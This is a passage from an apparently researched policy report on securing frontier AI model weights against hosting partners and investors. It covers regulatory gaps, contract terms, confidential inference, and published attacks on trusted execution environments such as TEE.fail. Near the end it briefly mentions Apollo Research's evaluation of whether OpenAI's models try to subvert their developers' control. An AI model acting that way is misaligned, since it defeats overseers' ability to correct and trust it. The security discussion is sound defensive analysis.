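CFIUS and export controls each cover only part of this arrangement. CFIUS could object if MGX's stake in OpenAI came with technical briefings, but it does not review OpenAI's use of a data centre in Abu Dhabi, which is not a foreign investment in an American business. Commerce can set conditions for the chips in that data centre but is not enforcing its export rule on model weights. An investor with no right to see OpenAI's technology can therefore have the same chairman as the company that builds the data centre where OpenAI runs that technology.

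Stargate UAE does not give G42 the weights. OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to operate the machines, and a well-designed system would keep G42's staff away from the keys. The UAE would also risk its supply of American chips if it tried to steal a model. But it has more power over a site on its own territory than any shareholder, because its courts and police can give orders to people there. OpenAI could limit what a thief could take by running only released models at the site and keeping training and unreleased models elsewhere, though the released models' weights would still be worth stealing.

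### American investors

Neither CFIUS nor the export rules treat an American company's stake in an American developer as a security matter. Microsoft had an observer's seat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. It held about 27% of the company in October 2025. A Gulf fund with a 3% stake and only one of those rights could face a review. CFIUS has no power over Microsoft's investment, or over Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. SoftBank is Japanese, so its 13% stake in OpenAI falls under the rules for foreign investors.

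There is a good argument for treating foreign investors more strictly. A foreign government can order a company to hand over secrets and then protect it from American courts. An American executive who ordered the theft of the same secrets could go to prison, and the US government can inspect an American data centre without another country's permission.

That argument applies to what an investor might do deliberately. It is a much weaker reason to ignore theft from an investor's systems, because a Chinese intelligence service gets the same weights whether it breaks into an American cloud or an Emirati one. Even if the Commerce Department enforced its licence requirement for weights, the rule would limit where Amazon could send Claude's weights but would not set a standard for guarding them inside the United States.

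## Limiting what a partner can reach: contracts and confidential computing

Where the government sets no security terms, a developer can protect itself in two ways. It can sign a contract that limits what a partner may do with its access, which works mainly by deterrence. It can also limit the access itself by combining encryption with specialised chips, which prevents unauthorised access unless these protections are broken.

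### Contract terms

A purpose limit allows a partner to use information for only one job. Under one, an Amazon engineer could use details of Claude's architecture to tune a Trainium chip but not to design one of Amazon's own models. But it is hard to prove that someone misused an idea. The compute thresholds in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI avoid part of this problem, because a large training run leaves more evidence than the use of an idea does.

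A developer can also ask its partner to separate the team that hosts the developer's models from the team that builds competing ones. The FTC imposed both kinds of limit in 2017, when Broadcom bought Brocade, a maker of switches for data-storage networks. Broadcom also supplied chips to Brocade's competitor Cisco, and so had Cisco's confidential plans. The FTC's order let Broadcom use those plans only for its work for Cisco, required a firewall between that work and Brocade's business, and provided for an outside monitor.

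A cloud company that hosts Claude and trains its own models is in much the same position as Broadcom, but no regulator is known to have ordered such a separation. Without a monitor, the developer has to trust that the firewall is being kept, as Nucleus's other investors did when Amazon's fund promised them one. Even a strict firewall doesn't cover the chief executive, who is responsible for both the hosting and the model-training teams.

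Named-person access means that the partner lists everyone who may see the developer's files or work on its servers. A list of 20 people is short enough for proper background checks, and it narrows the search after a leak. But the list keeps other people out only if the login system and door locks enforce it. It does not stop a listed person from misusing their access, and Anthropic may or may not count that person as an insider.

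An audit right lets the developer, or a firm it hires, examine the host's logs and buildings. An incident-notice clause requires the host to report a break-in within a set time after noticing it. A host that stole the weights itself would not report the theft, and other hosts may be slow to notice one. If a host takes 60 days to discover a theft and must report it within three days, the developer may not learn of it until day 63. Cutting the deadline to one day would save only two days.

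Deletion is hard to prove because a partner can show that it erased one copy but not that no other exists. The problem is easier to manage if the partner holds only encrypted files and the developer controls the key, since destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. This works only if nobody kept the key or a decrypted copy, and it does not affect what engineers remember.

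| Contract term | How it works | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit | Deterrence | Open reuse of a method | Reuse that looks like independent work |
| Named-person access | Prevention, if the systems enforce the list | Most of the partner's staff, and thieves using their accounts | People on the list |
| Separate teams | Deterrence; prevention only with separate buildings and systems | Casual sharing between colleagues | Executives in charge of both teams |
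| Audit | Deterrence | Careless or repeated breaches | A single quick theft, or altered logs |
| Incident notice | Limits the harm afterwards | Continued access by a thief | The copy already taken |
| Developer holds the keys | Prevention | Reading of stored files | Reading of weights in use |
| Deletion | Deterrence; prevention if the developer destroys the only key | Later theft of old copies | Hidden decrypted copies and remembered methods |

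### How confidential inference works

A developer can protect stored weights by encrypting them and keeping the keys to itself, but a chip has to read them unencrypted to run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large AI models. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), therefore describes a design in which the weights are readable only inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a machine that the hardware isolates from everything else running there.

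The developer first encrypts the finished weights and the description of the model's architecture. It can then store the encrypted files in the host's ordinary storage. The decryption key stays in a key management system, a service that releases or uses a key only for callers that meet set conditions.

When the host starts a server, it loads an agreed program into the protected environment. The hardware prevents the machine's operating system, and anyone who controls it, from reading the program's memory. The hardware also disables the debugging tools that engineers normally use to watch a program run. The program can communicate with the outside only through one narrow channel, which the host operates.

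The hardware then produces the attestation by calculating a fingerprint of the program's code and signing a document that contains the fingerprint and a new public key. The matching private key never leaves the protected environment. The key management system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those the developer has approved. If they match, it uses the new public key to encrypt the key that decrypts the weights, then sends the encrypted key back through the host, which cannot read it.

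Finally, the program decrypts the weights, loads them onto the AI chips and starts answering requests. If someone at the host had added a line of code to save a copy of the weights, the fingerprint would have changed and the key management system would not have released the key.

The design also gives the developer a record of activity at the host that doesn't depend on the host's logs. If the host reports that it started 500 servers last month, but the developer's key management system released the key 503 times, the developer can ask about the three extra releases. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key management system offline except when a server needs a key.

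Attestation relies on digital signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet, but they named no algorithms, so it is unclear whether those signatures are affected. A thief can also steal the encrypted files and hope to decrypt them years later, although the model would probably be obsolete by then.

The design covers only finished models answering requests. Training and fine-tuning would need their own protection, and one careless backup of the unencrypted weights would defeat the system. The paper's two example systems both protect users' conversations. One is from Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), a Stanford project that used confidential Nvidia chips for private chats with a model in the cloud.

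### Who still has to be trusted

The host's cloud usually includes its own key management system, which is the most convenient place to keep the key. But the host could bypass that system's rules and decrypt the weights. A thief who took over the developer's administrator account could also decrypt them by editing the rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that if the host controls the key, the developer can no longer be sure that the host cannot read the model.

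The developer could run the key system on a machine it owns. This removes the host's control, but the developer must then build the system securely and connect it to every cloud. It could also generate the key inside the protected environment and never let it out, as RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require. This is awkward on some current hardware because the environment has no permanent storage. The key would exist only in memory, so the program would have to run without interruption.

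Somebody also has to write the program that handles the weights. The developer cannot be sure that a program built by the host does not leak the weights, and the host and its customers cannot be sure that one built by the developer does not leak their prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's best answer is a reproducible build, in which both sides can read the source code, each builds the program from it, and they check that the results are identical.

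If engineers replace an approved program because it has a flaw, they must also withdraw its approval. Otherwise a thief could start the flawed version, and the hardware would correctly confirm that the server was running an approved program.

The developer also has to trust the chipmaker, since anyone who obtained the secrets behind the hardware's signatures could forge an attestation. The developer depends on the suppliers of the server's other parts and software too. Confidential inference prevents most of a host's employees from reading the weights, but the host still has physical control of the machine, and the developer still relies on a few companies whose work it can hardly inspect.

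### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the protected environments in Intel's and AMD's server processors. The attacker must attach a device to the server, at a cost of about $1,000, according to Unmitigated Risk. Two similar attacks had worked only on an older type of memory, but this one also worked on the current type, SecurityWeek reported.

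The researchers extracted the secret keys that the processors use for attestation. The attack also defeated Nvidia's protection for AI chips, which depends on the processor's attestation. A dishonest host with an attestation key could present an unprotected machine as a protected one, and the developer's key management system might then send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. Because that key decrypts the entire model, one such machine would be enough for the developer to lose the weights, even if the host protected all its other servers perfectly.

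Intel (2025) replied that the work did not change its position that physical attacks of this type were out of scope. Neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue a fix, according to SC Media. This position is reasonable for customers who mainly fear remote hackers and trust the cloud company to guard its buildings, but it leaves out the protection a developer would need against the cloud company itself.

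*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the attacks to the way current processors encrypt memory and finds that correcting this requires a change to the hardware, so a full remedy will have to wait for new chips. It proposes adding an organisation's endorsement to the machine's own attestation, and notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. Both measures would help against a visitor or a dishonest repair company, but they help little if the organisation that vouches for the machine and guards the building is the one trying to steal the model.

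Some attacks do not require physical access to the machine, so guards and cameras are not a complete defense. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which date from 2021. A developer could respond by refusing to release keys to processors of that generation.

These are laboratory results, and confidential computing still makes theft harder. An administrator with the right permissions might be able to copy the weights from an unprotected server's memory, but confidential computing means a thief needs a flaw in the protected software, control of the keys, or time alone with the hardware. That should stop most remote criminals and most of a host's staff. It would be a much weaker barrier against an executive who could send a team into the data centre.

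### Availability on AI chips

Nvidia has sold AI chips with confidential computing since the H100 in 2023. Microsoft began renting Azure machines with a single confidential H100 in 2024, and Google announced its own service with H100s in May 2025. These services fall well short of what a frontier developer needs, because a two-terabyte model would fill the memory of at least 25 H100s, and the protection would have to cover the connections between the chips as well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left those connections out of their design.

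Developers also use chips that may not support confidential computing. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, which elsiejang1 wrote after Anthropic's November 2025 deals with Microsoft and Nvidia, reported that Google's TPUs did not yet support it. Claude runs on TPUs as well as Nvidia chips, so protecting only the copies on Nvidia chips would not be enough.

If an AI chip has no built-in protection, a host can give a protected processor sole use of it. The weights then travel unencrypted between the processor and the chip, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight". Amazon writes the software for its own Mantle system, so Mantle protects the weights more against individual Amazon employees than against a decision by Amazon to access them.

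The best available evidence suggests that Google and Microsoft have offered confidential computing on some Nvidia chips, but no cloud is publicly known to run a frontier model this way on all the chips it uses. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on LessWrong, gives a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch systems of this type by mid-2027. These systems would be sold mainly on keeping users' conversations private, so developers might pay for weight protection as part of a product that customers want anyway.

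### Evaluators' terms compared with investors'

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside safety researchers see some of their most closely guarded material, and published the conditions in much more detail than those for investors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team's six members received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors.

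METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can require METR to remove only narrow categories of information agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architectures. In an earlier arrangement, described in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public.

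OpenAI's terms are stricter. It signed agreements with four organisations in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as offering access to "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data" where an assessment needs them. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

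One of the four, the nonprofit Transluce, published the conditions it works under in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each person and can reject them over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Those approved work at OpenAI's offices on its devices for six weeks, and have to ask for anything beyond the agreed models and records. They may study at least one internal model but cannot publish results about it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists cool-off periods among the protocols.

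| Term | Independent evaluator | Strategic investor that is also a host |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | Six from METR at Anthropic; six from Apollo Research at OpenAI | Number not public |
| Who approves them | OpenAI, in Transluce's case | Normally the host, which employs them |
| Place of work | The developer's offices | The host's own data centres |
| Length of access | Six weeks for Transluce; four months for Apollo Research | Into the 2030s, in Anthropic's largest contracts |
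| Financial interest | None, under Anthropic's criteria | Shares, computing revenue and often a competing model |
| Permission to use the technology commercially | None announced | Often, through a licence or resale agreement |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the four-month project in the table, which examines whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their developers' control. An evaluator like Apollo may learn more about unreleased models than some investors do, but it has no model of its own to improve, and the developer keeps custody of the files. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating", so no strategic investor could qualify.

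Evaluators also add some risk. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its passwords for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. If evaluators work only on a developer's laptops, a break-in at their own organisation should expose much less.

Developers could apply several of these terms to a partner's engineers. An Amazon chip designer could work on a laptop owned by Anthropic, see only the files needed for one project, and wait six months before joining a team that builds Amazon's models. These rules would protect research methods better than weights, because a partner that hosts the weights would still own the machines they run on.

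### What the safeguards cost

Encrypting data as it moves between processors and AI chips takes time. The delay matters little when a server loads a model, which it may do only once a week, but delaying every answer is more expensive. If encryption had increased the computing needed by a hypothetical 5%, it would have added about $120 million to the $2.4 billion Anthropic spent on serving its customers in the first half of 2026. The real increase would depend on the chips, the size of the model and how much data has to pass between chips.

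Confidential computing also makes faults harder to find. Engineers normally use performance counters and memory dumps to see why a model is slow or gives strange answers, but these tools could also reveal the weights. The protected environment has to switch them off, and the key management system must not release keys to a server in debugging mode. Engineers can replace the weights with random numbers in many tests, as chip designers do, but a fault that appears only with the real weights would take longer to find.

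Software updates also become slower, because each new version needs review and a new approved fingerprint. A developer that updates its software weekly on three clouds would have to approve at least 156 versions a year. The developer might also have to show the host more of its code. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the program in the protected environment contains no secrets and the host can inspect it. A developer whose software runs its models unusually fast might have to reveal how that software works in order to protect its weights.

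*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes RAND's strictest design, for sites that companies could build today with proven technology. The sites would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because those limits make them unsuitable for most other uses.

The biggest drawback of limiting a partner's access may be harm to the partnership, because cloud companies pay partly for joint engineering. If Anthropic kept Annapurna's engineers away from Claude's architecture, they would have less information to guide the design of the next Trainium chip, and Claude might run less efficiently on it.

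Confidential computing therefore suits partners that only need to run a model better than partners with rights to its weights. Amazon only needs to run Claude to sell it through Bedrock, so no one at Amazon has to read the weights. Microsoft's licence includes rights to OpenAI's weights and to the code for fine-tuning them. OpenAI could let Microsoft's engineers adapt a model inside a protected environment without seeing the weights, but Microsoft would have to accept less access than it negotiated.
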